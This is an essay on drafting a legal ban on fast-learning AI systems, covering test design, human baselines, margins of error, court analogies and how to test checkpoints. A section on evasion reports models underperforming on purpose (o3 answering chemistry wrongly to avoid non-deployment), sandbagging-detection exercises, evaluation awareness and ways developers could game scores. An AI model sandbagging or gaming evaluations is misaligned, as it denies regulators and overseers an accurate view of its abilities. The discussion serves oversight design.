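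The definition applies only for the purposes of section 238, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019), so it determines which projects count as AI for the Pentagon. A spam filter that improves as users mark messages would qualify, however fast it improves. The current general definition of AI in federal law refers to predictions, recommendations and decisions, and doesn't mention learning.

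The North Dakota Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Study* (2026), a background memorandum for a committee studying AI beyond human control, describes AGI as capable of "a broad range of diverse tasks with minimal task-specific training", citing an IBM explainer in a footnote. The phrase has no legal force there, but legislators may borrow from such papers, and "minimal" could mean three examples or three days on a thousand processors. The same paragraph of the memorandum also describes AGI as learning without any task-specific training, which is a stricter test.

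### The choices a drafter has to make

A drafter first has to decide whether the law covers a model or a model with its harness. A model can't be tested alone. Burden and colleagues point out that a language model without an interface is an "inert matrix" that nobody can instruct. They recommend that officials specify the additional software in advance and make it the same for every model. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest a simple kit for testing agents: a command line, a way to run Python programs and a tool for editing files. That is enough for them because they only need to know which models are better than others. A ban needs a test that measures something closer to a system's best performance, because that is what its users will eventually get.

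The summary by Sanders and Casar covers any system that someone "can easily" modify to reach the forbidden level. On one ARC-AGI-3 game, an outside team's harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent. Switching on two memory settings is plainly easy, but a month of fine-tuning by a skilled team is harder to classify. A statute could define "easily" numerically, for example by covering any change that costs less than $100,000 and takes less than 30 days.

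A legal definition of an "unfamiliar" task would work better if it described how officials make the tasks, because an examiner can't prove that a system has never practised anything similar. The definition could require people with no ties to the developer to write the tasks after training has ended, using rules that no published test uses. A court can check dates and contracts much more easily than it can inspect a neural network for relevant knowledge.

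The statute also has to specify which kinds of task the threshold covers. Burden and colleagues began with 14 abilities and kept the four they thought most pertinent to general-purpose models, though they accepted that another selection could be defensible. They left out planning, memory and the ability to understand other people's minds. That may suit the AI Act, but these three belong in the schedule of a ban on superintelligence, because a system would need them all to outmanoeuvre people who were trying to stop it.

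The drafter then has to choose the people with whom examiners compare the system. Their average score isn't enough. If everyone scores 50 per cent on one test and scores on another are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the averages are the same, but a system that scores 37.5 per cent does worse than everyone on the first test and better than 37.5 per cent of people on the second. Burden and colleagues therefore want to know how human scores are distributed, and suggest screening or grouping participants by education and expertise.

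A drafter could use the median of all adults, including those who give up, instead of the median of those who finish, but only if at least half of them finish. Otherwise the median adult has no finishing time or number of moves to compare. Only six of the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games were finished by more than half of their players, so the examiners would need easier tasks. Comparing a system with the very best people is harder still. Burden and colleagues estimate that it would take about 100,000 participants to confirm that only one person in 100,000 can solve a question. Testing whether a system learns at some multiple of the median person's speed takes far fewer participants than testing whether it is "better than all humans".

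The right limit depends partly on which resource examiners count. One way to choose it is to work back from the danger. If a trade takes an apprentice 156 weeks and inspectors visit every 13 weeks, a single copy that learns 12 times as fast as an apprentice could master the trade between visits, so the limit should be below 12. If the inspectors came once a year, it should be below three. These limits are based on calendar time, which can't be worked out from a count of moves or examples alone. But if the law counted weeks, a model might become illegal without anyone changing it, because it would learn faster on newer chips.

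Moves or examples are therefore more stable units to count, but the limit will be partly a matter of convention. Hobbhahn and colleagues would set theirs at the score of a known model that officials consider borderline. A ban could similarly forbid systems that learn more efficiently than a named model. Developers would know exactly what to compare their systems with, at least while the named model remained available. But the limit would not show how a system's learning compares with a person's, and legislators would have to explain why that model was the last acceptable one.

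When a system learns some tasks faster than others, the verdict can depend on how the statute combines results across tasks. Burden and colleagues found that the method of combining results mattered much less for the language models they examined, perhaps partly because the four domains suit language models. OpenAI's o1 averaged 5.33, 5.26 or 5.19 on their scale, depending on the type of mean, and most other models varied by less than 0.1. They found that the choice of threshold mattered more than the type of mean. They also considered requiring a model to pass in three of four domains. This rule is easy to explain to a jury, and it prevents one exceptional result from making up for several poor ones.

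Any rule will be hard to apply to results near the limit. Burden and colleagues judge that a threshold of 4.0 would match most people's idea of a general-purpose model, and give GPT-4o as an example of a model it would include. Their table, however, gives GPT-4o an average of 3.90, while a much smaller model, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1, averages 4.13. A statute has to say what happens when a result is that close, so it needs a margin of error.

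### A sample clause, applied to GPT-6 Astra

A short clause that makes each of these choices could read:

> (1) No person may deploy, or continue to develop, an AI system that the Agency has found to be a rapid general learner.
>
> (2) A system is a rapid general learner if, in at least four of the six task families in the Schedule, it scores at least 80 per cent on the efficiency scale and uses, on average, no more than half as many actions as the median adult who completes the task.
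>
> (3) The Agency shall test the system with the general-purpose memory features and tools that its developer uses or offers to customers, but without software written for the test tasks.
>
> (4) The Agency may make a finding only if the 95 per cent confidence interval for each result lies wholly beyond its limit. If an interval includes a limit, the Agency shall consider other evidence of what the system can learn.
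>
> (5) The Agency shall apply the edition of the Schedule in force when the system's training began.

The Schedule would contain the tasks, the human results and the scoring formula. The six families could follow the six kinds of learning in Google DeepMind's framework. The ARC-AGI-3 games rely heavily on only three of these kinds, so requiring four means nobody can be convicted over puzzle games alone. The clause needs both tests in subsection (2) because an efficiency scale like RHAE caps the credit a system gets for beating people. The limit of half is only an illustration.

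Astra has published results for only one family of tasks, so the Agency couldn't make a finding against it. If the Schedule contained only the ARC-AGI-3 games, the outcome would depend on subsections (3) and (4).

| What the clause provides | Efficiency score | Moves for every 100 a person makes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard harness for every developer | 62.7% at best | Not needed | Legal |
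| Developer's general features, no margin of error | 98.6% at maximum effort | 48.3 | Banned |
| Developer's general features, with subsection (4) | 98.6% at maximum effort | 48.3, with an interval of perhaps 43 to 54 | Other evidence needed |

The first two rows differ only in the harness. Preserved reasoning and compaction are general features that OpenAI recommends to customers, so subsection (3) would include them. A developer could otherwise avoid this by withdrawing the features from sale, so the subsection also covers features the developer uses itself.

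The interval in the last row is an estimate. Astra used 51.7 per cent fewer moves than the human baseline on average, or 48.3 for every 100 human moves. If that figure varied from game to game with a standard deviation of 20 (an invented value), the 95 per cent interval for 55 games would run from about 43 to 54, which includes the limit of 50. To be confident that a system averaging 48.3 was below 50, examiners would need about 530 games, nearly four times as many as ARC Prize has made. Playing the same 55 games repeatedly would reduce the effect of luck within each game, but wouldn't show how the system does on other games.

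### What intelligence tests in death-penalty cases can teach

American courts have already had to decide what a test score near a legal limit means. In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the Supreme Court ruled that executing people with intellectual disabilities is unconstitutional, and left the states to work out how to identify them. Clinicians look for low intellectual functioning, difficulty with everyday life, and onset in childhood. The usual guide to low intellectual functioning is an IQ score of about 70, two standard deviations below the average of 100.

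Florida turned the guide into a strict limit, so a prisoner who scored above 70 couldn't present other evidence of disability. Florida's courts rejected Freddie Lee Hall's claim because the scores in evidence ranged from 71 to 80. The Supreme Court struck down the rule in *Hall v. Florida* (2014) because an IQ score represents a range. For a score of 71, the 95 per cent confidence interval is 66 to 76. The Court held that states must let a prisoner whose score falls within the margin of error present other evidence, but not that everyone with a score of 71 is disabled. Two years later, Florida's supreme court found that Hall was intellectually disabled.

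Subsection (4) of the sample clause follows *Hall*. If a system's score is near the limit, the Agency can't clear it on the score alone and must consider other evidence, which might be direct tests of hacking.

*Hamm v. Smith* raises the further problem of how to treat several scores. Joseph Clifton Smith, a prisoner in Alabama, has scored 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74 on IQ tests. A federal district court reasoned that the 72 could mean a true score of 69, heard the other evidence and set aside his death sentence. Alabama argued that five scores above 70 are stronger evidence than any one of them. The statistics partly support this. The scores average 74.6, and if their errors were independent, the margin of error on the average would be about 2.2 points instead of five, putting the whole range above 70. But the errors may not be independent, because one cause, such as practice, could have raised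 several of the same man's scores. The Supreme Court sent the case back in 2024 to find out whether the appeals court had relied on the lowest score alone, and heard argument on the treatment of multiple scores in December 2025.

An AI developer could easily produce hundreds of scores, so a statute should specify which one counts. Choosing the system's best setting first and then averaging new runs at that setting would be better than using the highest score, because the highest of hundreds of runs will be partly due to luck. The best setting seems right for a ban, since anyone can run a system that way.

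The comparison with IQ tests fails in several ways:

- **The harness isn't a measurement error.** Astra's scores of 62.7 and 98.6 per cent at maximum effort are measurements of two different combinations of model and software. No margin of error should bridge them, and averaging them would describe a system that nobody uses.
- **IQ tests have a reference population.** Publishers calibrate them on large samples of people, and the prisoner belongs to the population that the sample represents. There is no comparable population of AI systems, and a test that works on people may measure something else in a machine.
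- **Clinicians can diagnose intellectual disability without the law.** A court that doubts a score can ask a psychologist about the prisoner's daily life. No profession has an agreed way to recognise a dangerously fast learner, so the score has less to check it against.
- **The costs of a mistake differ.** In *Hall*, giving the prisoner the benefit of the doubt means at worst that he spends his life in prison instead. Giving a developer the benefit of the doubt could leave a dangerous system running. That is a reason to let the Agency suspend a system while it gathers more evidence, which the sample clause doesn't do.

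### Are learning-based definitions better at settling claims?

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) asks which definitions of AGI would let independent evaluators agree on whether a system has met them. He sorts definitions into five families by what they count as an achievement, and rates an example of each as high, partial or low on five criteria. He doesn't total the ratings because that would hide the disagreements.

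| What the definition counts | Clear test | Breadth | Clear on autonomy | Clear comparison group | Stable over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Ability to replace paid workers | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Position on a scale of levels (Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
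| Matching a well-educated adult on adapted psychological tests | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Learning efficiency (Chollet) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

Learning efficiency and the psychological tests tie for the best profile, and performance definitions have the worst. Aguilera Briones objects to performance definitions mainly because whoever makes the claim can choose the tasks and the people for comparison. The autonomy column records whether a definition makes clear if a system must set its own goals or can just answer prompts, not which one it requires.

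These ratings are one person's judgement, and Aguilera Briones says that others still need to apply the method independently. Some of the ratings also look too generous to learning efficiency. The "high" for a clear test fits the ARC-AGI puzzles but not Chollet's formula, which no one can calculate. The "high" for the comparison group is hard to reconcile with ARC Prize's decision in April 2026 to replace the second-best player with the median one. On breadth, Aguilera Briones himself notes the criticism that the tests may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle.

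He found that learning-based definitions did not support the claim that AGI already existed, partly because AI systems still did badly on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025. The best commercial models have since mastered that test, so a definition that relied on it alone might now support that claim.

Aguilera Briones rates definitions on how well they settle claims, which is what a court needs. He notes that a definition meant to trigger protective action early would have different priorities, because it could tolerate false alarms that a court could not. His ratings would therefore be a poor guide to a learning score used as a warning sign. For instance, the comparison group would matter less if a high score led only to another week of tests.

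### The objection that the law would be vague

The US Constitution forbids criminal laws so vague that ordinary people can't tell what they prohibit or that officials can enforce them arbitrarily. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people previously convicted of crimes with "a serious potential risk of physical injury", partly because judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and guess its risk. Developers could make a similar complaint about a ban on systems that match people across "a broad range of domains" or learn with "minimal" training.

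A numerical test answers much of this complaint. The Court explained in *United States v. Williams* (2008) that a law is vague when it is unclear what fact it forbids, not merely because that fact is sometimes hard to establish. Under the sample clause, the fact is a set of test results, so a dispute over whether Astra averaged 48 or 51 moves would be about evidence.

The harder complaint is that a developer can't know a system's score before building it, even if the law defines the score perfectly. The sample clause reduces the problem by making it an offence only to deploy or continue developing a system after the Agency's finding, so nobody would go to prison for an unexpected result. However, the law would permit the first creation of a forbidden system, which supporters of a ban may find unacceptable.

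Drug law offers a compromise. Because chemists were slightly altering banned molecules to create legal ones, the United States has since 1986 treated unlisted substances as illegal if they are substantially similar to listed drugs and intended for human consumption. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that a defendant knew the substance was controlled or knew the features that made it substantially similar to a listed drug. The Court added that requiring knowledge eases concerns about vagueness. A ban on development could likewise punish only people who knew that a system was likely to cross the limit, perhaps because an earlier version had come close. Proving this would be hard for a sudden jump like the one between Claude Opus 5 and Astra.

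### The objection that a private test-maker would write the law

If a statute used ARC-AGI-3 as its test, the non-profit ARC Prize would in effect decide what counts as a crime, because it designs the games, recruits the human testers, writes the scoring formula and can revise all three. Aguilera Briones credits it with numbered versions and disclosed incentives, but notes that the test's designers keep substantial control over it. The designers also have interests of their own, since Chollet and Mike Knoop, who co-founded ARC Prize, founded Ndea, a company that aims to build AGI.

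American courts have objected to private lawmaking. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers and the miners' representatives set wages and working hours for the whole industry. But governments routinely use private standards, for example in building and electrical codes. Federal agencies that adopt an outside standard in a regulation have to name the edition, and later revisions don't apply until the agency adopts them. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court allowed a private company to calculate figures for a telephone subsidy because a government agency makes the final decision.

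The same approach would work for a learning test. The Agency could adopt a dated edition of a third party's test after public consultation, and subsection (5) would prevent the test-maker from changing the law by revising the test. ARC Prize's April 2026 revision would have had no legal effect until the Agency approved it, and even then it would not have applied to systems already in training.

But a fixed edition goes out of date. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend reviewing benchmarks, thresholds and procedures every six months. They would count a benchmark as saturated once the three best models are within one percentage point of the maximum. That schedule may work for a regulator that assigns extra duties, but it is very fast for a criminal law, particularly if each revision needs consultation. The Agency would probably have to keep the limit and the kinds of task fixed for several years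 and replace only the individual tasks, after checking with human volunteers that the new ones are about as difficult.

Countries that adopt a foreign test face a version of the same objection. ARC Prize recruited its testers in San Francisco, so a British law that used its baselines would compare AI systems with people recruited in California. Aguilera Briones thinks that a country can reasonably use a standard written elsewhere if it can audit the standard, contest revisions, certify results locally and abandon it when necessary. For a learning threshold, the country would need at least to repeat the human tests with local testers. At ARC Prize's cost of about $13 per tester per game, having ten people play 55 games each would cost roughly $7,000, much less than a single run of Astra.

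## Applying the threshold: when to test, who tests and how developers could respond

Under the sample clause, the Agency can act only against a system that already exists, whereas supporters of a ban want to stop developers from building one. Nobody can measure how efficiently a system learns until its developer has trained it. Regulators can take measurements earlier, but the earlier they measure, the less they find out about how the system learns.

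### Testing an unfinished system

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and examiners could test each one. Suppose a developer plans a run of 10²⁶ computing operations, and the law requires a test at 10²⁵ and at every doubling after that. Examiners would test the model at 1, 2, 4 and 8 times 10²⁵ operations, and again at the end of the run.

An unfinished model can do badly on a test even if the finished system will learn well. Developers usually pretrain a model on text first and train it to reason at length later. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, models with only pretraining still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, while Claude Opus 4.6, which also had reasoning training, scored 93 per cent. A checkpoint from the last day of pretraining could therefore look harmless shortly before the model became a fast learner. Examiners could give each checkpoint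 short, standard reasoning training before testing it, but that training would have to keep up with developers' secret methods.

If a checkpoint crosses the limit, the forbidden system already exists, and the regulator can only stop the training and make sure nobody uses that checkpoint. Sanders and Casar allow for this in their summary, which has the new agency monitor systems "at all stages of the lifecycle" and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence it finds.

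A warning line well below the limit would give regulators more time, though not always enough. A line at 25 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 would have flagged Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8 per cent under the official harness, so OpenAI would have had no warning of its own before Astra's results in September. Once any system crosses the line, every developer with a large training run under way should therefore have to submit checkpoints.

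The Sanders–Casar bill already has something like a lower line, because it also bans systems with "precursor characteristics". In Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), Del Schlangen objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. This is a good objection to a lower line backed by prison sentences, but it would be much weaker if crossing the line only led to more tests.

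Tests also need time. Phillips (2026), in *Call Me A Radical*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has promised that the company will wait two weeks before using any new frontier model to help develop later ones. A statute could require such a delay of every developer and give examiners access to the model during it.

Banning only deployment would be simpler, but it would leave a large gap because it would not cover harm a system causes during internal testing. S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), would impose duties on a company once it takes steps to start a large training run, but a company that didn't comply would be barred only from deploying the system. The bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody. OpenAI was still running its own tests on the models that broke into Hugging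 Face in July, so it had not deployed them under this definition.

Testing after release is too late for some systems. In December Amazon released Ergo, a model that anyone can download, fine-tune and run on their own hardware, according to Phillips. A regulator can order a company to switch off a service, but it can't recall a downloaded model from thousands of private computers. Before such a model is released, examiners would have to consider what users could plausibly add to it.

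### Computing power as an early filter

Before training begins, a developer does know how much computing it plans to use. The EU's AI Act relies on this. According to Pinsent Masons, its recitals state that developers should know before they finish a model that it will pass the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, because large training runs take considerable planning. S. 2938 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. The European Commission estimates that training a model at the EU's threshold costs tens of millions of euros, so either threshold would exempt most universities and small companies.

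It does little harm if a filter catches harmless systems, because they only have to take the test. Missing a dangerous system is the serious mistake, and computing power predicts ability too loosely to rule that out. Years of ever larger language models hardly moved the best score on ARC-AGI-1, and then reasoning models raised it sharply. The number of training operations also can't explain why Astra's score depended so much on the harness.

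The other weakness is that developers keep learning to do more with the same computing. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a system that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁶ in eight months and no longer exceed the threshold in S. 2938. After about 27 months, it would take a tenth of the original computing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR researcher who makes a similar point, that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency rather than more computing.

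The researcher was comparing computing power with perplexity, a measure that OpenAI wants the industry to adopt. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it hasn't seen, and lower is better. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the logarithm of perplexity for several models. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a recent model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty was equivalent to choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens, and the recent model's to choosing between 2.1.

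Perplexity is attractive to a regulator because developers already track it and an examiner could measure it at every checkpoint, before any reasoning training. It may also be an early sign of learning ability. Pachocki notes that GPT-3, which was a large advance on this measure, could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. But he adds that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which value. He expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

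Perplexity has serious faults as a legal limit, and Pachocki concedes most of them. Developers test on different data, so their figures aren't comparable. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures, because they come from its own internal code. A regulator could solve both problems by testing every model on the same secret collection of text. A harder problem is that training a model to reason greatly increases its abilities without lowering its perplexity, so a developer near the limit could stop pretraining just short of it and put the rest of its budget into reasoning.

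These faults matter less if the law uses computing power and perplexity only to decide which systems to test. A sensible rule would require a learning test for any system that crossed either threshold, so that low perplexity would still trigger a test if a system was trained too efficiently to cross the computing threshold.

### When the developer wants a low score

ARC Prize designed its rules for companies that want high scores, but several of those rules would also help a company facing a ban get the low score it wants.

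| ARC Prize's practice | When a company wants a high score | When a company fears a ban |
|---|---|---|
| One minimal harness for every model | Keeps out strategies that engineers have written for the games | Understates what the system can do with its usual memory and tools |
| Discounting gains from practice on similar games | Stops practice from passing as quick learning | Gives the company a defence: it practised, so the score doesn't count |
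| Secret games | Stops practice on the exact questions | Still useful, but can't make a system try |
| Testing through the company's own online service | Lets ARC Prize test commercial models cheaply | Leaves examiners unsure what they tested |

ARC Prize's paper acknowledges that a model may use its own tools behind the company's service, where outsiders can't see them.

A company might not need to hide anything to get a low score. Astra scored 17.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 at its "low" reasoning setting under the Standard harness, so its developer could have submitted that version. The sample clause's rule on memory features, together with a duty on examiners to find the system's best setting, would prevent this. To answer the defence based on practice, the law could provide that practice never voids a high score but may lead the Agency to order a second test with unfamiliar tasks.

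Deliberate underperformance is harder to deal with, and a model may do it without its developer's encouragement. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported that OpenAI's o3 sometimes answered chemistry questions wrongly on purpose after reading that a high score would keep it from deployment. The researchers designed the situation to provoke this behaviour, so the result doesn't show how often models do it in ordinary tests. But a ban would put every model in a similar situation, and nobody could keep a well-publicised criminal law out of the training data.

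The British institute AISI reported in December 2025 on an exercise in which one team trained some models to underperform and another tried to identify them. The second team couldn't do so reliably by studying the models' behaviour. A little further training on the tasks restored the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been trained to underperform.

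That ambiguity is a bigger problem for a law based on skill than for one based on learning. If a small amount of training raises a system's score from 5 to 90 per cent, the system was either hiding its ability or learned very quickly. A learning threshold is meant to catch fast learners, so both explanations justify further investigation, though examiners would need to know which was true before prosecuting anyone.

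Developers have mostly had reasons to show off their systems, so there is little direct evidence of how they would behave under a ban. Experience in other industries suggests that some would cheat. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they ran. Researchers found the higher emissions by measuring exhaust on the road. An AI regulator could likewise compare a system's test results with its ordinary work. If a model learns a customer's unfamiliar software in an hour but can't finish the tutorial level of a simple game, either the test is flawed or the model is performing below its ability.

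AI models can also recognise when they are being tested. OpenAI expects "further increases in evaluation and training awareness" as models improve. Puzzle games in a famous format are particularly easy to recognise, which is another reason to include tasks that look like everyday work.

Hiding an ability wouldn't make a system legal under either American bill, though it would make the offence harder to prove. Both bills define superintelligence to include systems that someone can easily modify to reach the forbidden level, and a system that regains its ability after a few hours of training fits that description. S. 2938 also lists "hiding its true capabilities" as a form of scheming, but it defines scheming as behaviour by an AI system to deceive its designers or operators. This part of the bill would therefore miss the most obvious way to cheat, in which a developer deliberately trains a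 model to fail tests, because the developer would not be deceived.

A regulator could reasonably ask for the following:

- **The model's weights**, so that examiners can run it on their own machines and give it further training.
- **Records of the training run**, including checkpoints and any training on tasks that resemble the tests. A sudden fall in a learning score late in training would need an explanation.
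- **Results on other tests.** A system that learns much more slowly than others with similar perplexity and programming skill deserves a second examination.
- **A signed statement from named managers** that the company has not trained the system to underperform, with penalties for lying and protection for employees who report it.

Examiners could also study recordings of the games. A system that plays level 4 expertly and then moves aimlessly on level 5 might have met a new rule it couldn't work out. But if this happened in game after game, examiners should suspect that it wasn't trying.

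### Keeping the tasks new

Each time examiners use a secret task, somebody may leak it. ARC Prize has shown that known games are poor tests of learning by publishing a program that replays recorded human moves and scores 100 per cent on all 25 public games.

Leaked tasks could help a dishonest developer train a model to recognise the test and fail it deliberately, since a high score would make the model illegal. But leaks are more likely to harm an honest developer. If leaked games spread across the internet, its next model might learn them during pretraining, score far higher than its learning ability warranted, and become illegal. The Agency would then need enough unused tasks to show that the first result was wrong.

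ARC Prize guards one set of its private games tightly but has to send the other to companies' online services. A regulator that held a model's weights could keep its tasks in-house by running the model on computers with no outside connection. However, it would then have to guard copies of the most valuable models in the world. Testing on sealed machines at the developer's own site would avoid moving the weights, but the developer's staff might see the tasks.

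If five companies each submitted two large models a year and every model were tested on 55 new games, the Agency would need 550 games a year, about four times as many as ARC Prize has made for ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize tested 414 candidates to get its 135 games, so at the same rate the Agency would have to design nearly 1,700 candidates a year, and these would cover only one of the six kinds of learning in the sample clause. A program could generate tasks with less work, but tasks from one program tend to resemble each other, and ARC Prize blames this kind of similarity for the practice effects on its first two tests. In practice the Agency would have to reuse tasks for a while, which makes sealed testing more important.

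A test also needs replacing when systems reach the top of its scale, as Astra did on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize then designs a new one to measure the remaining gap between AI and people. This makes sense for research but would undermine a ban. If a statute always referred to the newest ARC-AGI test, it would rely on tasks chosen because current systems fail at them. Astra might have been illegal in September under ARC-AGI-3 and legal again when the next test replaced it, without any change to the model. The Agency should instead choose replacement tasks that are as hard for people as the old ones, regardless of how well AI does on them.

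### A fixed test or one that an agency updates

Legislators have to decide who may change the test. They have already made this choice for limits on computing power, in three different ways:

| Law or bill | Who can change the computing limit |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission, by delegated act |
| S. 2938 | The energy secretary proposes a new definition, and Congress must approve it by joint resolution |
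| Sanders–Casar bill | The secretary of the new department, every year |

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the thresholds and supplement the benchmarks as technology develops. The Commission does this through delegated acts, a kind of secondary legislation that the European Parliament and the member states' governments can block.

A fixed test gives developers clear notice, and officials can't quietly relax it under pressure from companies. But developers and their models would know the test better every year, and scores would eventually approach the maximum. An agency can replace an outdated test quickly, but if it can also change the limit, it decides what counts as a serious crime. S. 2938 avoids this by requiring Congress to vote, which is slower. Only about six weeks separated Opus 5's score from Astra's, and Congress rarely passes anything that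 fast.

A learning threshold allows a compromise that a computing limit doesn't, because the legal limit is separate from the tasks used to test it. The Agency could replace tasks on its own authority, but only the legislature could change the required score or the comparison with people. Developers could challenge a new batch of tasks in court if they could show that people found it easier or harder than the last.

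In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to InfoCom, the limits could change as confidence in safety techniques grows and human abilities develop, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before its models passed each one. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. It would also be difficult to put into a criminal statute, because confidence in safety techniques is a matter of opinion and the companies asking for a higher limit would have the best information about those techniques.

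### Who runs the tests, and what they cost

Developers know their systems best and could test them most cheaply, but a company should not judge the test that decides whether its own product is legal. A non-profit such as ARC Prize is more independent, but it has no power to demand weights or records. A government agency can have that power. S. 2938 would assign testing to the Department of Energy, along with "blind model evaluations" and independent outside assessments where feasible. According to Tom's Guide, the Sanders–Casar bill would have a new Department of Artificial Intelligence inspect powerful models before release.

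The Agency could also split the work between two groups. One would write the tasks and recruit the human testers, and the other would run the AI systems with no say in the tasks. Corrupting a result would then usually require help from both groups.

Money isn't the main obstacle to testing, judging by ARC Prize's published costs. Its 12 Astra runs, covering six reasoning settings with two harnesses, cost about $358,500. If the other five kinds of learning cost as much to test, a full examination would cost about $2.2 million. Testing four earlier checkpoints at one setting each, at about $17,000 per checkpoint for each kind of learning, would add roughly $400,000. The total is small beside a training run that costs tens of millions, and the law could require the developer to pay it.

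Human baselines cost even less. If each of ARC Prize's 486 testers attended once, their fees and bonuses totalled between $56,000 and $83,000 for all 414 candidate games. This excludes the cost of the staff, the test centre and the studio that designed the games, which was probably much higher.

S. 2938 would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up its testing programme, but Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) points out that the bill provides no new funding. If the department had to find the money elsewhere, it would probably rely on existing tests, which developers' models have already encountered.

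A disputed test should be fairly easy to re-run if the Agency keeps the exact weights, the harness, the settings, the tasks and a recording of every move. ARC Prize's game engine can replay a recorded session exactly, and its testing code is public, so a court's expert could confirm that the recorded moves earned the reported score. A replay can't show whether the system performed as well as it could, or whether someone helped it before the session began.

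For that, another team would have to run the system again. Language models' answers vary from run to run, so the second team should have the system play each game several times and report the spread. The team could use the same games, because a copy of a model with fixed weights and no saved notes keeps nothing from the first test. The team would have to work from the weights the Agency had stored, though, since the developer might have trained a newer copy on those games. If the dispute is about the human baseline instead, the Agency will have to find new people, because someone who has already played a game can't come to it fresh.
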